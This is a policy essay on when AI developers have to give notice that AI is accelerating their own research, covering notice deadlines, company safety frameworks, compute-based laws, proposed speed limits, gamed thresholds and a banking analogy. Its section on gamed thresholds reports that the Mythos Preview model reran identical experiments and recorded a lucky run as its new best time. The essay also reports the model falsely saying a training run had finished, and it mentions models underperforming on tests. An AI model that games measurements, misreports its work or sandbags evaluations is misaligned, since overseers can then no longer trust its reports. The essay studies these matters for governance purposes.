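The *minimum content* of a notice has to be more than "we have crossed the threshold", because the recipient couldn't tell from that whether the pace was 2 or 4. An estimate with its range, the period it covers and a list of what the holder has left out would be far more useful.

The event that starts the notice period can matter more than the length of the period. Suppose a company has 30 days to give notice, and its pace passes 2 on 1 March. The test scores that show this come in on 1 May, analysts finish their work on 15 June, and executives sign the finding on 10 July.

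| The clock starts when | Notice is due |
|---|---|
| The pace passes 2 | 31 March |
| The company has the scores | 31 May |
| Its analysts finish | 15 July |
| Its executives sign the finding | 9 August |

Counting from 1 March is useless, since nobody would know until May that a notice had been due in March. Counting from the signature is simple, but it doesn't limit how long the analysis takes, and a company that doesn't want to report can always ask for more analysis. Counting from the scores avoids both problems if an outsider can tell from the company's records when the scores came in. A rule could also count from the signature but set deadlines for the executives to sign a finding, whatever the result.

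The *default* has to cover a company that makes no finding as well as one that gives notice late. A fine deals with late notice. If a company hasn't ruled out a doubling by the end of the quarter, the rule can require it to give notice as if it had found one.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic must publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days of the company itself finding that the model poses such a risk. Its policy sets no deadline for deciding whether a model does. The duty covers risks from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and from automated research. Because the analysis is published rather than sent to officials first, they learn of the risk at the same time as everyone else.

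The 30-day clause applies to a particular model, but the finding in Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing was about the company's overall pace and the models it expected to build. A company could therefore conclude that its progress was about to double without having any model that started the 30-day period.

Outside review of redacted risk reports has the same gap. It is required only once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the acceleration threshold, and a finding about the company's pace doesn't establish which model, if any, has crossed it.

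The clause is fairly strong when it applies. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic can remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic then asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. These must cover whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the company. The reviewer must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish what it likes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

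The review can come late, however, because it depends on the regular risk reports. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. If a model crossed the threshold the day after that cutoff, about seven months could pass before a report covered it, and the reviewer's comments could take another month. The company's 30-day analysis might come out much sooner, but nobody outside the company would have to check it.

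Neither clause mentions a government. In its policies of October 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones. The July 2026 policy contains no such promise. The closest thing in it is a plan to share recommendations with policymakers on detecting and responding to novel biological and chemical threats.

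The old promise would have covered automated research, because a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job would have needed the stronger protections. But Anthropic switched those protections on in May 2025 because of weapons risks, and later models needed them for the same reason, so a notice that a model needed them would not have shown whether research was speeding up.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This information may include the model's relevant characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk. The list is sensible, but there is no deadline, and "aims to" is a weak commitment. The word "unmitigated" weakens it further, because a company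 that had reached the acceleration level could withhold the information if it thought its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for public disclosures about models and some outside testing, but not for notifying a government when a model crossed a threshold. If a model reached the Critical level of self-improvement, the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Officials might then have learned of the most serious acceleration the framework described by noticing that development had halted.

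### Laws that count computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training ends, which is reasonable because companies plan and pay for their computing power in advance.

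Along with the notice, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, but it learns about the model either way because the provider must notify even if it contests the classification. If the provider doesn't notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

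Compute is easy to write into law because anyone with the records can count it. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸, so they reach the European line in

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. An auditor can compare this with electricity bills and job logs. Nobody has to agree on a benchmark or a baseline, or estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

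The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. Because the duty rested on an executive order, President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the proposal.

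Neither number would have revealed much about acceleration. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power can triple both in a baseline year and in a year when progress is twice as fast, so a regulator who counted only compute could not tell the two years apart.

Faster progress in algorithms can even move capable models below the threshold. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year in which algorithms became 3 times as efficient, and about 3.7 × 10²³ after a year in which they became 27 times as efficient. The Commission can change the threshold, but to do so in time it would already have to know about the acceleration. And a leading developer crosses the threshold with every new flagship model, so its notices mainly show that it is still training large models.

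The procedure would suit acceleration better than the number does. A law could presume that AI has doubled the pace when an agreed index rises at a stated rate, require notice within two weeks, and let the company argue afterwards that something else caused the rise. The company would then have to explain any doubts about the cause to an official and could not use them as a reason to withhold notice.

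### California's law and the bills of 2026

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, also uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

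The summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular report on acceleration, since they go to a named office and concern models that the public hasn't seen. But the law defines catastrophic risk by the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A doubled pace of research is not such a harm, so a company could describe it in a summary or leave it out. State officials could still ask for it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

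Bills in Congress have mostly tied notice to incidents and dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. It might cover automated research, depending on how broadly regulators read "dangerous". The bipartisan FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. A speedup in which nothing goes wrong is hard to call an incident, though it might belong in the assessments. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared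 committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Anthropic's draft bill would put a duty to notify on outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of one of three kinds (biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that evade their developer's control), they would have 72 hours from completing their assessment to report it, and the government could then block the model's release or use. An evaluator who found only that AI had doubled the pace of progress would have no duty to report this, and one who did find a listed risk could delay the notice by taking longer over the assessment.

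Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Massachusetts may impose a different duty before Congress does. Its Senate passed a provision for independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed on the wider bill on 3 December.

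### Pacing and speed limits

More ambitious proposals address the acceleration itself. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. IFP found the word vague and suggested a definition under which analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or helping society withstand what new models can do. A company paced this way might still improve its models much faster than companies do today.

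In IFP's plan, then, crossing a threshold leads to mild restraint. Disclosure is separate and doesn't wait for a threshold. IFP wants companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends in research automation, and it wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks. The restraint would depend heavily on that information. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Officials who had only the independent figures might not have known there was a possible speedup to respond to.

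Anthropic's chief executive wants a firmer rule that combines notice with restrictions on development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.

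Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During that time, it won't use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead.

The wait limits how often one model's improvements can feed into the next. If every model has to wait *W* days before it can help with its successor, there can be at most 365/*W* rounds in a year. That is 26 rounds with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. When a new generation takes several months, a two-week wait makes little difference. If AI ever cut the cycle to one week, a 14-day wait would stretch it to three weeks and a 90-day wait to about 14 weeks. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these figures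 suggest.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the rule Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei replies in effect that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The gap between 14 days and 60 again seems to reflect the competition problem.

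One clear advantage of a speed limit over a threshold for the rate of progress is that nobody has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI. The limit applies whenever a model is significantly more capable than the last. But an outsider does have to know when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, who would verify that companies kept their commitments and would report incidents. Although a duty to notify can work without any restraint, a speed limit needs some such source of information, because nobody can enforce a waiting period without knowing when it began.

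*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a notice that starts a waiting period. A developer would send an auditor a *hash* of each saved version of a new model. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

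With this design, a developer that files late only prolongs its own wait. This neatly solves the problem of starting the clock, since the developer now wants it to start early. The rule still relies on the developer's judgment in one place. It covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and the developer makes the initial decision about whether a version meets that threshold. It would face a penalty if that decision later proved wrong.

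annawang credits the broader idea to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, whose tentative proposals include letting only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier do or assist with AI research. That would allow little more than one round of self-improvement a year.

| Proposal | What starts the duty | Notice | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's plan | Crossing thresholds that analysts have yet to set | Regular publication, whatever the pace | Incentives to move resources to other work |
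| Amodei's outline for a law | A frontier model starting training or internal use, or a significantly more capable model | Risk assessments and serious incidents | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and powers to block training and release |
| Anthropic's own pledge | Training a model that advances the frontier | None | A wait of 14 days |
| Nine-month rule (Lifland and colleagues) | Using an AI system for AI research | None | Only systems trained at least nine months earlier |
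| Filing rule (annawang) | A substantially more capable model | A hash sent to an auditor | A wait of 10 to 90 days |

None of these would require a company to notify a government when AI doubles the company's rate of progress. That duty would be simple to add to a speed limit, but it would be a mistake to let the same finding trigger both the notice and the limit. Whoever makes the finding would face the kind of pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic if it triggered a 90-day wait, and much less if it only required a letter.

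## How fixed thresholds are gamed, outrun or redefined

A company that would rather not give notice can slow its research, but changing the number the notice depends on is usually easier. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist then advising the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people have something to gain from its value.

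An auditor can learn something about research from the amount of code merged, as long as nobody gains by changing that amount. If a law required notice once merged code per person had risen tenfold, a company with a ninefold increase could have its models write more compact code and otherwise carry on as before. Its measured increase would stay below the threshold while its research sped up.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, describes a case in which a user wanted the model to make some code run faster. After doing the useful work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code and could improve the best time only by luck. In its notes, it gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one lucky run of 7.473 as a new best. A company that can estimate its pace in several defensible ways can similarly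 report whichever estimate suits it.

Thresholds can also fail when nobody is gaming them. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities, since a model that failed them could hardly speed up research much. In one task, making a language model train more than 4 times as fast counted as 4 to 8 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview made it train nearly 52 times as fast on average. Recent models had passed almost every threshold, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities.

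### Ways to avoid a crossing without slowing down

The simplest way to game a fixed threshold is to choose a flattering baseline or estimator. In April 2026 Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores on a capability index and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three points it chose for the break between the lines. A company that published only the lowest figure could have said its pace had less than doubled. Anthropic published the range, which is the right practice.

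The choice of models also affects the result. The calculation ignores any model that doesn't set a new high, so the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on it, as a commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out. Excluding that model kept the ratio up. An outsider should be suspicious of a single figure without alternatives, or of a method that changes between reports. A rule can guard against this by fixing the method before the data arrive. If the holder later finds a better method, it can run both for a few reports.

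A holder can also accept that progress is faster but credit people instead of AI. That claim is hard to disprove, because researchers and models work on the same projects and the details are usually secret. One warning sign is that the explanation stays the same from model to model while staff use AI more and more. Another is that the company double-checks only the claims that AI did something important. The best protection is a record of AI's part in each advance, which staff keep as they work, and a reviewer who can question them about it without their managers present.

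*Delaying the determination* works whenever the notice period starts with the holder's own finding, and it need not look like stalling. In April, Anthropic argued that a rise in the scores up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models, since nobody had yet observed what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. The argument is correct, but a company that applied it to one model after another would never find a crossing, because the evidence would always concern a model it had already assessed. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" avoids this problem by allowing a finding based on expectation, and Anthropic used it in November. A rule could also require findings about the company's overall pace and make the company revisit old findings when later models supply the missing evidence. The company's records would show any long gap between the date of the data and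 the date of the finding.

*Moving work outside what the rule measures* takes more effort. Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models that the company finds significantly riskier than those it has already reported on, including at least any it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company that had someone approve each batch of experiments with a click could argue that its research was no longer fully autonomous. It could also have a contractor do the research, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to proposals for AI policy in California, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) say such imitations are an obstacle for rules that count training compute, because an imitation can perform about as well as the original with a different amount of compute. Moved work still needs chips, so if a rule covers all the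 computing power that a company owns or pays for, an auditor can look for bills that exceed the reported use.

Finally, the holder can *rewrite the threshold*. A redline shows every changed word, but the holder's motive is hard to judge. If every change raises the threshold just before a model reaches it, the changes deserve more suspicion than a mix of increases and decreases would.

Models may also underperform on tests, which would make progress look slower than it is without the holder doing anything.

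### Anthropic's rewordings from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has published its changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can follow this kind of revision more closely there than at most companies.

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, and replaces preset tests with an argued case | Preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
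| March 2025 | Splits the threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Describes acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of the rewrite that also dropped the company's firmest commitments |
| April 2026 | Requires double the rate of progress expected without AI | Readers could take the old text to mean doubled productivity |
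| July 2026 | Also requires double the fastest past rate, and makes further acceleration "likely" instead of possible | A constant or slowing pace shouldn't count, even if AI is what sustains it |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, named its tests in advance, and the company's board was supposed to approve them. In 2024 Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Its experience with its research tasks supports that view. Several models in a row would have set off a trigger based on those tasks, and by April 2026 the company regarded passing them as almost no evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. But a fixed threshold lets an outsider compare a test score with a number instead of having to weigh an argument.

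Anthropic had also departed from the 2023 policy before changing it. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy. It thought the new tasks tested the same ability better, and that the policy was ambiguous about whether replacing them required an amendment first. It judged the risk from all its lapses to be minimal. An honest improvement would probably look like this replacement, but so would an attempt to avoid an awkward result. Publishing results on both the old and the new tasks would have shown which it was.

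The April 2026 change had larger consequences. Readers had pointed out that the February text could mean either a doubled rate of progress or doubled productivity, and Anthropic said it had always meant the rate of progress. The old wording supports this, since it mentioned "AI progress" and not researchers' output. But in a survey Anthropic reported the same month, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). By that estimate, Anthropic would have been past the threshold if it had referred to productivity.

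Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also replaced its baseline, the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. This too can be an honest correction, because if better training methods had already raised the ordinary pace since 2024, using the fixed baseline would have wrongly credited AI with that increase. But anyone can measure progress from 2018 to 2024 for released models, while estimating the rate without AI depends heavily on confidential data.

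In July, Anthropic said the threshold would not be crossed if the pace of research stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that whatever was slowing research could continue to cancel out AI's help. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", not a steady pace.

The July change is hard to reconcile with what the company wrote in April. The Mythos Preview documentation argued for judging by AI's own contribution rather than the overall pace, which hiring or more compute could also raise. After July, a large contribution from AI was no longer enough to cross the threshold unless the overall pace had also doubled. Each condition makes sense for detecting a feedback loop, but requiring both means that neither is enough alone. The April document also said that the threshold should apply early in such a loop,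 before the acceleration became extreme, and a stricter condition makes that harder.

The timing could also look suspicious, because the change took effect on 8 July, about a week before the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the threshold. But METR's later figures imply a pace without AI of about 1.18 times the old average, and the older condition already required double that pace. The extra baseline would therefore have made the condition harder to meet only if the company's fastest earlier stretch had been more than 18% above its average.

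The strongest evidence against bad faith is that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, although METR's main estimate was slightly below two. If Anthropic had been rewording its policy to avoid this finding, it could easily have cited that estimate to say it hadn't met the threshold. But it made the announcement in a securities filing, where investors might welcome fast progress, so a holder may sometimes be tempted to exaggerate acceleration instead of hiding it.

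### Who made Mythos Preview better

Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic concluded that this wasn't the kind of acceleration its threshold describes, mainly because the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved and reported that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the advances were secret. External reviewers received more detail, but the public couldn't check the explanation.

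The company's other evidence was one-sided in the way described above. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. The company looked into each one and found it smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only positive claims creates a bias. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It could also have discussed the question with some of those who said no.

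Anthropic also calculated what the fourfold gain its staff reported would mean for overall progress. It put the result below two and estimated that reaching two would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. This is far above Cotra's estimate of about tenfold. If algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast, as in the policy's own example, Anthropic's figure implies that algorithmic progress grows with labour to the power

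ln 3 / ln 40 ≈ 0.3

compared with Cotra's 0.5. By October, Anthropic's staff were informally putting their uplift at about 12. With an exponent of 0.3, this makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, and with 0.5 about 2.2 times. Both exponents are defensible, so a holder who may choose one after seeing the survey can decide whether the company has crossed. The exponent is therefore something for a rule to fix early.

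The finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold depended most on Anthropic's experience of using it. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to staff and watching their work, that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. The documentation gives examples of the model's failures, such as confusing a training run's target with its progress and reporting that the run had finished. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to others, and it held the finding with less confidence than for any earlier model.

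The explanation for the jump is plausible and fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. But METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, so even if people were mainly responsible in April, the same explanation would have been wrong six months later. A company should therefore have to provide new support for such an explanation with every model. A reviewer who has seen the secret details could at least state publicly whether they support it.

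### Prompt corrective action in American banks

The best-studied numerical triggers come from banking. When an insured American bank fails, an insurance fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its depositors. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank may be tempted to gamble, because they keep any winnings while the fund bears most of the losses. Supervisors who give such a bank more time can make its failure more expensive.

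In the 1980s, supervisors gave many banks more time to meet minimum capital standards. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet them. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problems. The supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO thought they should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to.

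Congress passed such a system the same year, under the name *prompt corrective action*. It depends mostly on a bank's capital, which is its assets minus what it owes. The table gives the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets. A bank must also meet ratios that weight assets by risk.

| Category | Capital ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Regulators can restrict deposits that the bank obtains through brokers |
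| Undercapitalised | Less than 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 3% | Regulators must take stricter action |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower definition of capital | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A critically undercapitalised bank can stay open longer only if its main regulator and the FDIC agree and document why this would better serve the law's purpose.

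The system had its first severe test in the 2008 crisis, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the results. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below the 4% line or one of its equivalents. Only 30 of them were open at the end with adequate capital and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 270 had failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first crossing a line. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, the loss rate was 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had crossed a line, but the difference could be due to chance.

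The triggers came too late because a bank's capital falls only when it records losses, after its loans have already gone bad. Nearly half of the failed banks that fell below a capital threshold did so in the last two quarters before they failed. National Mortgage News' *Why Capital Is a Poor Predictor of Bank Failures* reports that banks that failed between 2008 and 2010 most commonly went from well capitalised to failure in nine months. Other measures gave earlier warning. GAO found that an unusually high level of bad loans (one standard deviation above the average) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%.

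Banks also had some control over the ratio, because they could delay recording losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 95, so its capital ratio is 5%. If loans worth 3.5 have gone bad and it records the whole loss, its capital falls to 1.5 and its assets to 96.5. The ratio is then about 1.6%, and regulators should generally close the bank within 90 days. If it records only 0.5 this quarter, the ratio is about 4.5% and the bank still counts as adequately capitalised. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, listed delays in recording losses among the reasons why reported capital could misrepresent a bank's condition.

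Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 to measure how much inspections correct the figures banks report. Banks often revised their accounts just after an examination, and these revisions explained up to half of the fall in capital over the five years before a failure. A trigger based only on the banks' original reports would have applied even later. Someone with access likewise needs to check the acceleration data a holder reports, however precisely the rule defines the threshold.

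The inspectors general found that, by early estimates, losses in the crisis were a larger share of assets than in the 1980s and early 1990s, though FDIC officials thought it was too soon to compare. The triggers may still have helped, since losses might have been worse without them. GAO also recorded benefits that don't appear in figures on failed banks. Banks often held more capital than the law required to stay clear of the triggers, and state officials under pressure to keep a bank open could point to a law that required them to close it.

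A bank that raises its capital to avoid a trigger becomes safer. Triggers for disclosing AI acceleration data have no equivalent benefit, because a developer can avoid them by adjusting its baseline, which makes it no safer and leaves the public knowing less.

There is little support in the record for leaving the decision to supervisors either. They had usually noticed the problems, and more than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. Yet in many cases supervisors did nothing or acted only days before the bank crossed a threshold or failed. A companion provision let them act against bad management and risky loans before capital fell, but most supervisors rarely used it because they preferred other tools, according to the inspectors general.

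The results of discretion depended on who used it. Some banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Correia and colleagues estimated the effect of strictness by comparing banks that happened to have federal examiners early in the crisis with banks that happened to have state ones. Banks with stricter examiners were more likely to be closed, and those that failed were closed about a year sooner. Their failures cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to assets. Banks with stricter examiners also lent less.

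### Updating an arbitrary line

The flaw in the bank triggers was known before the crisis. Peek and Rosengren (1996), in *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, warned that capital lags behind a bank's condition and that the triggers would probably come too late. *History of the Eighties*, an FDIC study, found that supervisors in the 1980s had usually restricted troubled banks before the new triggers would have required it. The law still relied on capital in 2008. In 2011, 23 of the 29 specialists that GAO surveyed wanted to modify the system, and many favoured tighter ratios or an additional trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, preferred a ratio that takes bad loans into account directly.

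Despite such a record, Weil and colleagues defend numerical thresholds, though they grant that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is useful even though nothing special happens at 66. They worry more about thresholds that nobody updates, which they expect to become obsolete, and they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They recommend that a law name a competent body to update its thresholds, set regular review dates, and state its purpose so that the body can't stretch or shrink the law's scope at will.

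Anthropic updates its threshold often, but it makes the changes itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect the day it is published. In April the company described the threshold's purpose as catching a feedback loop early, and in July as catching the onset of dramatic self-improvement. A purpose written down beforehand would have given readers a standard for judging the July wording.

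A notice period would also help. If new wording took effect only after three months, and the company had to report under both wordings until then, it could correct a bad threshold without escaping one it was about to cross. The company would have to do one extra calculation per report, and outsiders could see whether the change had altered the result.

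## Holding the holder's judgment to account

A holder with discretion can keep quiet without having to game or rewrite a threshold, and outsiders then have to decide what its silence means. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their customers. Their work helps explain what Anthropic disclosed between August and December 2026 and what it kept back.

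### When silence means bad news

Suppose companies each have news worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Outsiders know the range but not the value of any one company's news. A company can prove what it knows or stay silent, but it can't lie. If outsiders assume that a silent company has average news, they value that news at 50, so every company with better news gains by disclosing it. The companies still silent then have news worth between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so those with news above 25 disclose too. The average for silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and eventually to zero.

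Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*. If it held in practice, disclosure rules would be unnecessary, because outsiders would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent. The argument also covers vague statements. A developer with a speedup of 1.3 would gain by telling a worried regulator that the figure was below 1.4, so if a developer says only that its figure is below 2, the regulator should assume it is just below 2.

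What counts as bad news depends on the audience. A regulator may fear a fast pace and an investor a slow one, so if the holder discloses nothing, each should suspect the pace they fear.

People are usually less suspicious than the argument assumes. American makers of salad dressing could once choose whether to print nutrition labels. Low-fat dressings usually had them, while many fattier ones didn't. Alan Mathios found in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) that the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales once a law made labels mandatory. Many shoppers had evidently not taken a missing label as a warning.

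Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that proving the news costs the company 20, perhaps because rivals learn from the proof. Let *t* be the value at which the company doesn't mind whether it speaks. Silence then covers everything from 0 to *t*, and outsiders value it at the average, *t*/2. At the turning point, speaking and silence are worth the same:

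*t* − 20 = *t*/2

This gives *t* = 40, so the company discloses only news worth more than 40, and outsiders value a silent company at 20. A company with news worth 35 ends up with 15 if it discloses and 20 if it stays silent. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company with news worth 3.

In this example, companies disclose news only if it is worth at least twice what it costs to disclose. If disclosure costs 5, they withhold only news worth less than 10, and if it costs 50 or more, they all keep quiet. Lowering the cost therefore brings out more news without any threat of punishment.

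In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the same whatever the news. For acceleration data, the cost probably rises with the size of the speedup, because rivals can learn more from a laboratory that has tripled its pace than from one that has sped up by a tenth. The news a regulator most needs may therefore also cost the most to disclose.

Ronald Dye found another obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which applies even if disclosure is free. Outsiders may not know whether the company has any news, and a company without news can't prove that it has none. A company with bad news can then pass for one with nothing to report. Let *q* be the chance that the company has the news. Silence now comes either from companies that know nothing, worth 50 on average, or from companies that are hiding something worth less than *t*:

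*t* = [(1 − *q*) × 50 + *q* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × (*t*/100)]

| Chance that the company has the news | It hides news worth less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 80% | 31 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |

A company can hide the worst 9% of possible news even when outsiders are 99% sure that it has news. A regulator could prevent most of this by requiring every developer to measure its pace of development each quarter and confirm that it has done so, even without disclosing the result. Outsiders would then know that any developer that didn't disclose a result was withholding one.

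METR's work had a similar effect at Anthropic. Since 5 November, it has been public knowledge that the company holds detailed evidence about its acceleration, because METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen. Anthropic can no longer give the impression that it hasn't looked, so its remaining reason for silence is the drawbacks of disclosure.

### The August report and the 1.97 dispute

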